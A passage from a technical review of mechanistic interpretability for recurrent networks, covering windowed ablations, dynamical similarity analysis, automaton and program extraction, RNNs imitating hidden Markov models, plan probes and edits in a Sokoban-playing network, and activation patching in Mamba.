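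When 200 networks were trained from different starting points, their solutions fell into three clusters, all with the same inhibition. Two of the clusters were lopsided, with some sensory nodes inhibited more strongly and stronger self-excitation balancing this. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* uses latent circuits to argue that the form of the individual units also affects which solution a network learns.

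Inhibition of the irrelevant feature seems to contradict Mante and colleagues, who found little suppression. Langdon and Engel resolved this with another perturbation, which showed that their own networks carry an unsuppressed motion signal but hardly use it. They used a linear decoder to find a direction along which motion was equally strong in both contexts. Pushing the activity along that direction barely changed the network's choices, while an equal push along the circuit's motion direction shifted them. The same networks also have a selection vector, which Langdon and Engel consider a local linear description of the inhibition, so the experiment doesn't count against the selection vector in Mante and colleagues' account.

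There is no such test for the monkeys. Langdon and Engel fitted circuits to Mante and colleagues' recordings and again found inhibition. Suppression was weaker when the monkeys made errors, as the circuit predicts. But the fitted directions contained only 11% of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 7% in the other's.

### Ablations in a time window

In the two-equation example, the variable that determined the choice changed during the run. A method from 2025 and 2026 looks for such changes by silencing neurons only during a chosen window. It combines these ablations with Jacobians computed at every step of the network's actual path, not just at fixed points. This gives a series of effective connectivity maps, which show how strongly each unit influences the others at each moment.

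Holding x2 at zero for a while at the start of another run from (−0.1, 0.2) keeps x1 from moving, and after the release the state goes to the negative choice instead of the positive one. Silencing x2 after the state has settled has no lasting effect. The timing matters because the influence of x2 on x1, given by the Jacobian, is 1 − x1², which is close to 1 at the start and 0 at the attractors. Silencing x2 for the entire run, rather than in a window, would prevent any choice without showing when x2 matters.

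*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025 version) tests its method on two tasks with known mechanisms. In the first, a bump of activity rests, travels or jumps around a ring of neurons, and the method recovered the circuits for each behaviour. In the second, a network infers a hidden state from noisy observations. The hidden state could be decoded as well from the neurons the method selected as from the full network.

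The paper then examines a version of the memory task with a context cue, in networks whose units are each either excitatory or inhibitory. Recurrent excitation dominated the circuit that maintains the memory, while inhibitory neurons also contributed when the memory switched. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable and a separate gating circuit reorganised. A single ablation over the whole trial would not have distinguished the two circuits.

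The 2026 version, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, reports high precision on tasks with known mechanisms and more robust results than selecting neurons by correlation. It also applies the method to anatomically constrained networks trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset of mouse recordings. The ablations implicated vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, in the response to unexpected stimuli. Further experiments suggested that the timing of these cells' activity drives the network's prediction errors, which signal that a stimulus differs from the one predicted.

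This is evidence about the trained networks, and the result remains a hypothesis for the mouse. An ablation also shows only that the cells matter during the window. To test whether they encode the surprise itself, an experimenter could swap their activity in that window between runs with expected and unexpected stimuli.

### Comparing networks by their dynamics

Two networks can solve a task in the same way and still trace differently shaped paths. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, propose dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, to compare the rules of motion instead of the shapes. The underlying idea is conjugacy. Two systems with update rules f and g are conjugate if a one-to-one relabelling φ of their states satisfies

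g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x)).

Under a conjugacy, updating a state and then relabelling it gives the same result as relabelling it and then updating. Causal abstraction imposes a similar condition on interventions, but its translation can discard detail. Because a conjugacy preserves all the detail, it can relate two networks but can't reduce a network to a single counter.

DSA doesn't search for φ directly. It describes each moment by the current state together with several earlier ones, and then fits a matrix that predicts the next such description. A linear rule can approximate non-linear motion well if the description is rich enough. For the fitted matrices A and B, the distance is

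d(A, B) = min over C of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection. Ostrow and colleagues often report it as an angle between 0 and π.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of four designs on the three-sign memory task. A classifier could tell the designs apart from the shapes of their paths, but did little better than chance from DSA distances. These distances were close to zero, as they should be if all the networks use the same eight attractors. The opposite test used systems with different dynamics (two attractors, a line attractor or a single attractor) and gave them inputs that made their average paths indistinguishable. DSA separated the three kinds almost perfectly, using the noise around the averages. In a third test, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 when they distorted a ring attractor, but was almost π/2 between an open line and a closed ring.

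These results support DSA as a practical measure, but Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show in *Beyond DSA* that it isn't a valid test of conjugacy. A relabelling of states produces a particular matrix, which need not be a rotation or reflection, so DSA can give a large distance between conjugate systems. It can also give a distance of zero between systems that aren't conjugate, because many rotations correspond to no relabelling. This second problem would remain without any approximation, since some systems that aren't conjugate match perfectly even when their descriptions are exact and infinite-dimensional.

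*InputDSA* notes that DSA may also classify two similar systems as different if their inputs differ. The memory networks avoided this problem because they all received the same 64 input sequences, but researchers can rarely match inputs this closely when recording from two animals.

Godara and colleagues propose searching over relabellings instead and computing the matrix that each one implies. They tested this on logistic maps, which update a single number by the rule kx(1 − x), after applying a known relabelling to some of them. Their measure recognised the relabelled systems where DSA did not, but they had given it a family of relabellings that included the right one. For two trained networks, nobody knows the right family in advance, so the researcher has to decide how flexible a map to allow, as with the alignments in causal abstraction.

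## Recurrent networks read as finite-state machines

A dynamical portrait describes a network's resting points and the inputs that move it between them, so the network resembles a simple machine that switches between states. Since around 1990, researchers have tried to replace entire recurrent networks with such machines, called finite automata. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, one of which is the starting state. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol, and each state has an output.

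Two states are enough for the question "has an even number of 1s appeared?":

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | No |

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine passes through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, so it outputs no. As a causal model, it has a single variable S, updated by S(t+1) = F(S(t), x(t)). A recurrent network has the same form, with a vector in place of S.

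The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) reviews, determines how many states an automaton needs for a task. Two prefixes are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same answer. The smallest automaton has one state for each class of equivalent prefixes. Two networks that always give the same answers therefore have the same smallest automaton, however different they are inside.

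### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), the first extraction method, from 1991, grouped similar hidden states into clusters and treated each cluster as a state. The researcher had to decide in advance how finely to divide the hidden states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoided this by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher who can answer whether a particular string is accepted (a membership query) and whether a proposed automaton is right (an equivalence query). If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a string on which it fails.

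Suppose the correct strings are those with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. L* puts two prefixes in the same state until it finds a continuation that makes one a correct string and the other an incorrect one. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), which applies L* to robot control, uses the same example with letters instead of digits.

1. The teacher accepts the empty string and rejects 0 and 1. L* therefore needs a rejecting state, which 0 and 1 share for now. The answers for 00 (accept) and 01 (reject) supply the remaining transitions.
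2. L* proposes this two-state machine. It wrongly rejects 11, so the teacher returns 11.
3. L* now also tries the continuation 1 after every beginning. The teacher rejects 01 but accepts 11, so 0 and 1 need separate states.
4. The new three-state machine treats 01 like 0, and so wrongly accepts 010. Trying the continuation 0 separates 01 from 0 and creates a fourth state.
5. The four-state machine is correct, and L* stops.

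Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy because they only require running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can check a network on every string, so they built a second, rough machine from the hidden states. This machine begins with all hidden states in one region, and they run it alongside the automaton L* proposes.

Sometimes two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. Adding some continuation to both strings then makes the automaton classify them differently, while the rough machine must classify them the same way. At least one of the machines is wrong, and running the network on the extended strings shows which. If the automaton is wrong, L* receives the misclassified string as a counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, a small classifier splits the region. Every counterexample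 is therefore a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, the standard benchmark, in under two seconds each. It recovered the exact target language from 36 of 54 networks that had learned randomly generated automata. An older method that divides the hidden states by a fixed grid often produced more than 60,000 states and didn't finish within 1,000 seconds.

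Failed extractions can also reveal a network's errors. No finite automaton can check balanced brackets at unlimited depth, and with each counterexample L* extended its automaton by one level of nesting, up to eight. The search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. A network for recognising email addresses had made no mistakes on 2,000 test strings, yet it accepted "25.net". L* had built an automaton with 134 states for this network when time ran out, but the automaton's accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

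### Why matching outputs is not enough

Weiss and colleagues used hidden states only to search for counterexamples and never changed one. An interchange intervention on the entire hidden state would add nothing, because the network would continue exactly as if it had read the source's beginning followed by the rest of the base. IIA is then simply the share of these recombined strings on which the automaton and the network agree, so an automaton that matches the network on every string scores 1. (Transformers offer no such guarantee, because, as Grant and colleagues found, their other positions keep the history.)

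The swap becomes an informative test once the high-level model has more than one variable. The state of the four-state machine above can be written as two bits, one for the parity of the 0s and one for the parity of the 1s. Let the base input be the string 0 and the source input be the string 1, both of which the machine rejects. Copying only the parity of the 0s from the source makes both parities even, so the base run should now end in acceptance. A network with a separate subspace for each bit would pass this test. A network that stores the four states as irregularly placed points could fail it even if it classifies every string correctly.

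Networks trained on the same task can track state in different ways. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) used activation patching on transformers trained to track permutations. The results fell into two groups, even when the training runs differed only in the order of the data. In one group, patching intermediate activations specifically made the parity of the predicted permutation wrong, as expected if these models compute parity separately.

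Some extraction methods use the network's internal states more directly. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) starts with a separate state for each prefix in the data and merges two states only if their hidden vectors are close. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) found that training itself can merge states. They trained a 100-unit network on the parity of all strings of up to ten symbols, treated each distinct hidden vector as a state, and followed the network's updates to find the transitions.

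The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string. States then merged until their number was finite, at which point the network solved strings of any length (tested up to 10,000 symbols). All 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every later output. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity: if two nearby hidden vectors should lead to the same outputs and one already produces them, moving the other towards it reduces the error.

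The final automaton still had far more than two states. Merging the redundant ones with a standard algorithm gives the parity machine, but the network still represents them separately. An experimenter could test whether all of them encode parity along one shared direction by swapping the activations' components along that direction between runs, but van Rossem and Saxe did not intervene on the states. There is some reason to doubt that the states share such a direction, since *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) describes a network in which a linear decoder could not separate two of the automaton's states.

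### From a network to a program

A table of states becomes unreadable when a network stores numbers. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, instead convert a recurrent network into a short Python program. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that does the task with 100% accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state. For a linear update h(t) = Wh(t−1) + Vx(t), replacing h with Ah, W with AWA⁻¹ and V with AV has no effect on the outputs if the output weights change to match. MIPS chooses A to make the weights simple, and rounds any within 0.01 of a whole number.
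3. Convert the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the update and the output.

For parity, the resulting program keeps one bit that starts at 0 and flips whenever the input is 1, which is the same two-state machine. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already removed the tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 tasks the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to extract a program. In some of them the hidden states were slightly too noisy to convert. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network seems to compute with continuous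 values.

In the binary addition example, MIPS identifies the carry without testing it by intervening on the network. The network's hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS interprets as two bits, the output digit and the carry. To decide which cluster has which bits, MIPS tries all 24 labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Michaud and colleagues proved formally that this program adds ten-bit numbers correctly, but the proof does not cover the network.

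If the clusters form a parallelogram, the carry has its own direction, and an experimenter could swap the carry without changing the digit. Michaud and colleagues found parallelograms for some tasks and irregular arrangements for others, but they judged every program by its outputs and made no swaps. Chang and colleagues came closest to running this test when they successfully swapped carries in a different addition network.

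Even a swap test might not single out one program. The paper gives two programs for adding the last five numbers. One passes each number along a row of five variables and adds them up, while the other mixes the numbers and adds constants such as 190 and 480. Because the network is linear, the variables of both programs are different coordinates for the same state. Both programs would pass a swap test that allowed any invertible linear map, but a test restricted to rotations might reject both.

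### Extraction since 2025

Recent work has mostly extended these methods to more kinds of input and network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts automata that can handle infinite sets of input symbols, such as vectors of real numbers. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) learns automata for tree-shaped inputs using only a network's accept and reject outputs. Two other papers change the network to make extraction easier. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* alters a recurrent network's architecture and training, and *Weights to Code* (2026) replaces the rounding in MIPS with a transformer whose computation is discrete from the start.

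Interventions are rarer. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces attention heads in language models with short programs and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Predictions worsen less when the program's attention pattern resembles the head's. This shows how well a program can replace the head, but not whether the head computes its pattern the same way.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports transplanting hidden states between runs of a recurrent network that learns to navigate within each episode. Starting a new episode with a hidden state from a successful one reduced the typical time to settle on a solution from about 250 steps to 50. The benefit remained when everything outside a chosen subspace of the hidden state was randomised, so that subspace contains the information needed for the speed-up. However,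 the result was not predicted from an automaton or program, so the experiment locates the information but does not test whether the network implements a particular algorithm.

### Networks that imitate hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is an automaton that moves between its states at random and produces outputs with probabilities that depend on the current state. Neuroscientists use such models to divide natural behaviour into distinct modes. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to imitate them, to see how a network with continuous activity produces apparently discrete states. The update is

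h(t) = ReLU( W h(t−1) + V x(t) ),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and x(t) is pure random noise. The hidden state gives scores for three possible outputs, and the network picks one at random according to these scores. Since no output is correct at any particular step, training compares whole batches of sequences with batches from the target model.

The targets were chains of two to five states, a triangle of three states and a ring of four. In the two-state chain, each state produces its own preferred output 99% of the time and has a 5% chance of switching to the other state at each step. The trained networks matched the output frequencies and transitions of their targets. Torre and colleagues then studied networks with 150 hidden units in detail.

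Without noise, all activity converged to a single fixed point rather than to a separate attractor for each state of the target. Noise pushed the activity outwards into a loop whose radius grew with the noise variance. The loop has slow regions, each associated with one output, and fast passages between them. Each slow region leads into the next passage through what Torre and colleagues call a kick-zone, where the linearised dynamics have a few unstable directions.

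In the network for the two-state chain, six "kick neurons" control the passages, three for each direction. Each trio is silent in the slow region where its passage begins, close to its threshold in the kick-zone, and active during the passage. Each trio also excites itself and inhibits the other. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate noise and push the trios towards or away from their threshold.

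Torre and colleagues tested this circuit by changing activity in runs that began in the same state and received the same noise:

| Change, over 60 steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Silence the kick neurons | The network stays in its slow region |
| Remove the noise to the group that drives them | The network stays in its slow region |
| Double either of these | The state overshoots the next slow region |
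| Make the same changes to noise reaching other neurons | The network still switches |

The control in the last row makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would stop the switching. The experiment shows that the kick neurons are necessary for switching, but they may not carry the decision to switch. To test whether they do, an experimenter could record two runs that start in the same slow region and copy the kick neurons' activity from a run that is about to switch into one that is not. If these neurons carry the decision, the second run should switch too. The definition of an interchange intervention applies here because the unrolled network is deterministic when the recorded noise is treated as part of the input. Torre and colleagues did not swap activity between runs.

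Their results are evidence against the hidden Markov model as an account of the network's internal states. For longer chains, the networks produced the finer gradations by changing how the output weights line up with the loop, not by forming additional slow regions. The five states of the longest chain therefore do not correspond to five separate regions in the network.

The two-state case doesn't fit exactly either. The target hidden Markov model has a 5% chance of switching at each step, however long it has been in a state, so it stays for another 20 steps on average. In the network, the expected time until the preferred output changes depends on the position along the loop. It is more than eight steps in the slow regions and two to eight in the kick-zones. Replacing a hidden state in a slow region with one from the following kick-zone should therefore make the next switch come sooner,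 whereas the hidden Markov model predicts no change.

Decoding the target machine's current state from a network doesn't establish that the network implements the machine. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a transformer that predicts the outputs of a three-state hidden Markov model. The ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state given the outputs so far. An ordinary linear probe read these probabilities from the transformer almost perfectly, but changing the activity along the probe's directions hardly affected the transformer's predictions.

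| Directions from | Error in reading the probabilities | Error in the output after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

For each main direction of variation in the activity, the probe's weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activity barely varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny correlation. The ordinary probe relied on such directions, and they lay at almost a right angle to the ones that DAS found.

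## A Sokoban-playing network whose layers feed back

Researchers can test whether a network uses the directions that a probe reads by changing the network's activations along those directions. Two groups have done this with a Sokoban-playing network, using probes that decode its plan, meaning the moves it will make many steps later.

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. It can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there and the level is lost. A push that brings a box closer to a target may also block a corridor the agent needs later. Researchers often use the game to test planning because a player who always makes the most obvious push loses many levels.

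The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels. A channel holds one number for every square of the board, and each layer updates a square's numbers from those of the square and its immediate neighbours, with the same filters everywhere. Before each move the network runs through all three layers three times. One run is called a tick. If h1, h2 and h3 are the states of the layers and n counts ticks, then

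h1(n) = f1( h1(n−1), h3(n−1), board )

h2(n) = f2( h2(n−1), h1(n), board )

h3(n) = f3( h3(n−1), h2(n), board ).

The last layer therefore influences the first at the next tick. (Each layer also receives a summary of its own previous activity over the whole board, which the formulas omit.) Unrolling turns this loop into a chain of nine layer updates per move. A second loop runs through the game, because each move changes the board that the network receives next. An edit that changes one move also changes all later inputs.

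Training rewards the network for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each step. The network has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. Guez and colleagues found that it still solves more levels if it first gets a few steps during which the board stays fixed and its actions are ignored.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. They then used linear probes to try to decode, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe has five possible outputs, the four directions and "never", and its only input is one layer's 32 numbers at that square.

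They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Averaged over the five answers, the F1 score is 0.93 for the box probe on the second layer, against 0.25 for a probe that reads only what is currently on the square. The score for the agent's own path is 0.85 on the third layer, against 0.23 for the baseline. Probes that predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only somewhat better than their baseline. So the network seems to store its plan by place ("push right from this square") rather than by time ("push right in four moves").

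When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, its decoded plan became more accurate over the resulting 15 ticks. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one set of levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the mouth of a corridor, which blocks the agent from reaching another box at the far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to do so when it was fourteen. We would expect this if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

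Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the agent often gains such time by itself, by walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box. Making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. Most circles therefore seem to give the agent time for extra computation, although some may be accidents.

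### Writing a different plan

To change the plan, Bush and colleagues add the probe's vector for the desired answer to the layer's state at a square:

g_new = g + w.

Bush and colleagues built 200 "agent-shortcut" levels, in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 "box-shortcut" levels, in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The edit adds the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. The edit counts as a success only if the agent then solves the whole level using the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

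| Layer edited | Agent-shortcut, trained probe | Agent-shortcut, random probe | Box-shortcut, trained probe | Box-shortcut, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeed surprisingly often. In the agent-shortcut levels, their scores have a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points between probes, so some random vectors must divert the agent much of the time. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can make the agent less likely to take it. The box-shortcut result at the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it.

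Edits can also supply a plan that the network had no time to form. When it moved without waiting, the network solved none of 200 levels in which the obvious push would block a corridor. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the entrance box aside, let it solve levels that it otherwise failed. The results depended on the layer, and at the second layer the corridor vector worked well but the box vector did no better than a random one.

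Bush and colleagues repeated the main experiments on a DRC with a single layer that runs nine times per move. It solved 84.9% of new levels, and five waiting steps let it solve only an additional 0.8% of medium-difficulty levels. Its plan was readable and improved over the ticks. The agent-shortcut edits were very successful, and the box-shortcut edits were less so, but still clearly better than random ones. A network therefore doesn't need feedback between different layers to form this kind of plan. It doesn't need recurrence either, since both groups also found plans in networks without it, which build the plan up from layer to layer. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a network's plan doesn't improve with further steps, because the network starts the plan from scratch at each step.

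### The test on hard levels

The shortcut levels are simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on a standard set of hard levels, using their own DRC, which they had trained for about 2 billion steps. Their edit makes the smallest change that raises a probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level α:

h_new = h + p · max( 0, α − p·h ) / |p|²,

where p is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores for the other four answers to zero. Suppose |p|² is 4, α is 30 and the current score is 5. Simply adding p would raise the score to 9, whereas this edit raises it to 30.

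They report that they needed this method to see any causal effects on hard levels. A likely reason is that a fixed addition leaves in place the old direction, which may still have the higher score on a hard level.

| Probe | F1 | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

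The best case counts a situation as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works without leaving a box obviously stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the network tended not to make pushes that would make the level unsolvable. This is sensible, but it also gives each situation up to three chances to succeed.

The low score for the agent's own moves seems to contradict the agent-shortcut results. The two tests differ in many ways, including how they measure success, but the results probably differ mainly because the agent's path matters only while it isn't pushing a box. In the agent-shortcut levels, the edit acts on a walk without pushing, while the hard-level test includes every kind of move.

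### How long an edit lasts

Bush and colleagues add the "never" vectors at every step of the episode, and the direction vector until the agent has passed the square concerned. The layers keep updating the edited numbers between additions, so this is not a held intervention and is closer to the interventions in Saha's theory that add to what a variable's rule produces. The high success rates therefore show that the network follows an imposed plan while the vectors are being added, but not that it would keep to the plan without them.

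The hard-level scores measure only how the agent responds to the edit, so they don't settle this either. Taufeeque and colleagues give better evidence in a few small demonstrations. In a nearly empty level, they edited the box's direction for four steps, and the agent followed the edit each time. When they stopped, the agent computed a shorter route from its current position and abandoned the imposed one. They report that this happens in most cases where the imposed plan is worse than one the network can find. The box has moved by the time the edits stop, so the network forms a new plan instead of restoring the old one.

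When two paths were equally good, however, an edit on the first step alone was enough to commit the agent to either one. Without an edit, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. A brief push could have a similarly permanent effect in the tanh pair with two resting states.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that edits fail or fade because they change the plan only at the square where the box or agent currently is, while the network still represents the old plan on the rest of the board. Their later work on the network's weights makes this plausible.

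### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels hold the plan, so reading it doesn't require a probe. A high value in a "push right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent directions for boxes or the agent. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

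Writing directly into the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the box probe's best result of 82.5%. The improvement was much larger for the agent's own moves, from 20.7% to 53.2%.

The filters between these channels show how routes grow. For a row of squares numbered by i, and leaving out the gates, a "push right" channel r follows roughly

r_i(n+1) = c·r_i(n) + a·r_(i−1)(n) + b·r_(i+1)(n) + e_i.

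The a term extends a route forward from a box, and the b term extends it backward from a target. The input e_i is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. Weaker filters pass activity to the channel for another direction, which lets a route turn.

Neighbouring squares thus influence each other in both directions, as the two coupled units did. If an experimenter changes one square, its unedited neighbours push it back towards the old route at the next tick. On a 40 × 40 board, far larger than any in training, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the coupling by multiplying the recurrent filters by 1.2 extended the routes far enough to solve the level, but with a factor of 1.4 the plan could get stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere became chaotic.

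Three further interventions test parts of this algorithm.

| Proposed part | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative values spread back from an obstacle and erase a failed route | Make the negative values positive, in cases from 512 levels where a neighbouring part of the plan was collapsing | The neighbouring part survived in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, and in 48.9% in channels for the next ten or so |
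| Directions compete at a square, and the strongest suppresses the others | Remove the filters between "down" and "right" in one handmade level | Both routes stayed active |
| The route that connects first wins | Start the network with two unfinished routes, of 13 and 7 squares in total, each two squares short of the target | The agent took the longer route |

When the longer route was three squares from connecting and the shorter route was two squares from connecting, the network chose the shorter one. So the network usually finds short routes because they connect sooner, without comparing lengths.

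This bears on whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best, because they found no stored value for each plan. The later paper finds competing routes and treats the strength of their activity as a kind of value. It also calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on whether competition between routes counts as optimisation. The experiments confirm that the network chooses between alternatives, but not that it compares their expected rewards.

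The paper leaves two kinds of behaviour unexplained. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and nobody knows what determines when it switches. Small changes to the board that shouldn't matter can also change the plan. In four more networks trained from different starting points, the researchers found similar channels and extension filters, and in most cases the competition between directions. However, that evidence comes from examining activity and weights, not from editing the networks.

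### What a swap would test

In all these edits, as in the onion edit, the experimenter chooses the new value. A swap would instead copy the value from the network's run on another Sokoban level. A full high-level model would have a variable for each direction at each square, with rules for extending, erasing and choosing routes, and would have to predict everything that follows the swap. The network's return to a better plan would count as a success for the model if the model predicted it at the right tick. Neither group ran a test like this.

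One of Bush and colleagues' demonstrations comes close, although they don't describe it that way. They let the network form a plan and then added a wall across the route, which is equivalent to copying the entire state from a run without the wall into a run with it. The network replaced the blocked route in all five examples they show. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network changed its plan in only three of five examples. A model that searches afresh at every step would change its plan in all five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. To test this, an experimenter could copy only the channels for part of a finished route into a run where that route is still unfinished, and see whether the rest of the route stops growing.

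## Mamba, a state-space language model

Each network discussed so far learned a single task. Mamba, a recurrent network that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, predicts ordinary text about as well as a transformer of similar size. It is a state-space model, so its state follows a linear update, but the coefficients of that update change with every token, which is why Gu and Dao call the design selective. Researchers have patched versions with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

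### How a selective layer works

A Mamba model is a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector for each token that carries information up through the stack. Within a layer, a short convolution first combines each token's values with those of the three tokens before it. Each channel of the result (one number x per token) then updates its own small state vector h. In slightly different notation from that of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, the update is

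h(t) = a(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + Δ(t) B(t) x(t), with a(t) = exp(−Δ(t) λ),

y(t) = C(t) · h(t) + D x(t).

Here λ contains learned decay rates and D is a learned constant. The layer computes B, C and the positive timestep Δ from the current token. A further gate, also dependent on the current token, scales y before the layer adds its output to the residual stream.

The timestep Δ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much of the new input x it adds. If the state is a single number and λ and B are both 1, a layer with Δ = 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds 0.1x. With Δ = 3, it keeps 5% and adds 3x, so the new token almost entirely replaces the old state.

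Unlike an attention layer, a Mamba layer can access information from more than three tokens back only through its own state h. In the counting GRUs, swapping the hidden state once made the network continue as if it had read the other sequence. Getting the same result in Mamba would require replacing h in every layer, along with the last three inputs to each convolution, because a swap in one layer leaves information about the original text in the others.

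### How far an intervention travels

Unrolling the model over the tokens of a prompt removes the loops, so the usual definition of an interchange intervention applies. The intervention's effect depends on where in the layer it acts.

| Value changed at token t | Effect |
|---|---|
| Input to the convolution | Changes what the layer writes at token t and the next three tokens |
| Timestep Δ | Changes how much of the old state survives and how much of token t enters it |
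| State h | Changes the layer's output at token t and, with decay, at all later tokens |
| Layer output | Leaves the layer's own state as it was, but higher layers can store the change in theirs |

None of these changes reaches a lower layer unless the model generates a new token from the altered output.

The decay has a simple form. A change δ in the state follows

δ(t+1) = a(t+1) ⊙ δ(t).

This formula is exact for changes of any size because a depends on the layer's input and not on its state, whereas the corresponding formula for the counting networks was an approximation for small changes. Every entry of a lies between 0 and 1, so an edit can only fade within its own layer, although higher layers may amplify it. In the one-number example, an edit shrinks to 14% of its original size after twenty tokens with Δ = 0.1, or to 5% after one token with Δ = 3.

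### The transfer studies of 2024

In 2024, three groups tried patching methods from transformers on Mamba. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied how the 2.8-billion-parameter model recalls facts. They ran it on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and then replaced the name with Pelé, which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" returned:

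indirect effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

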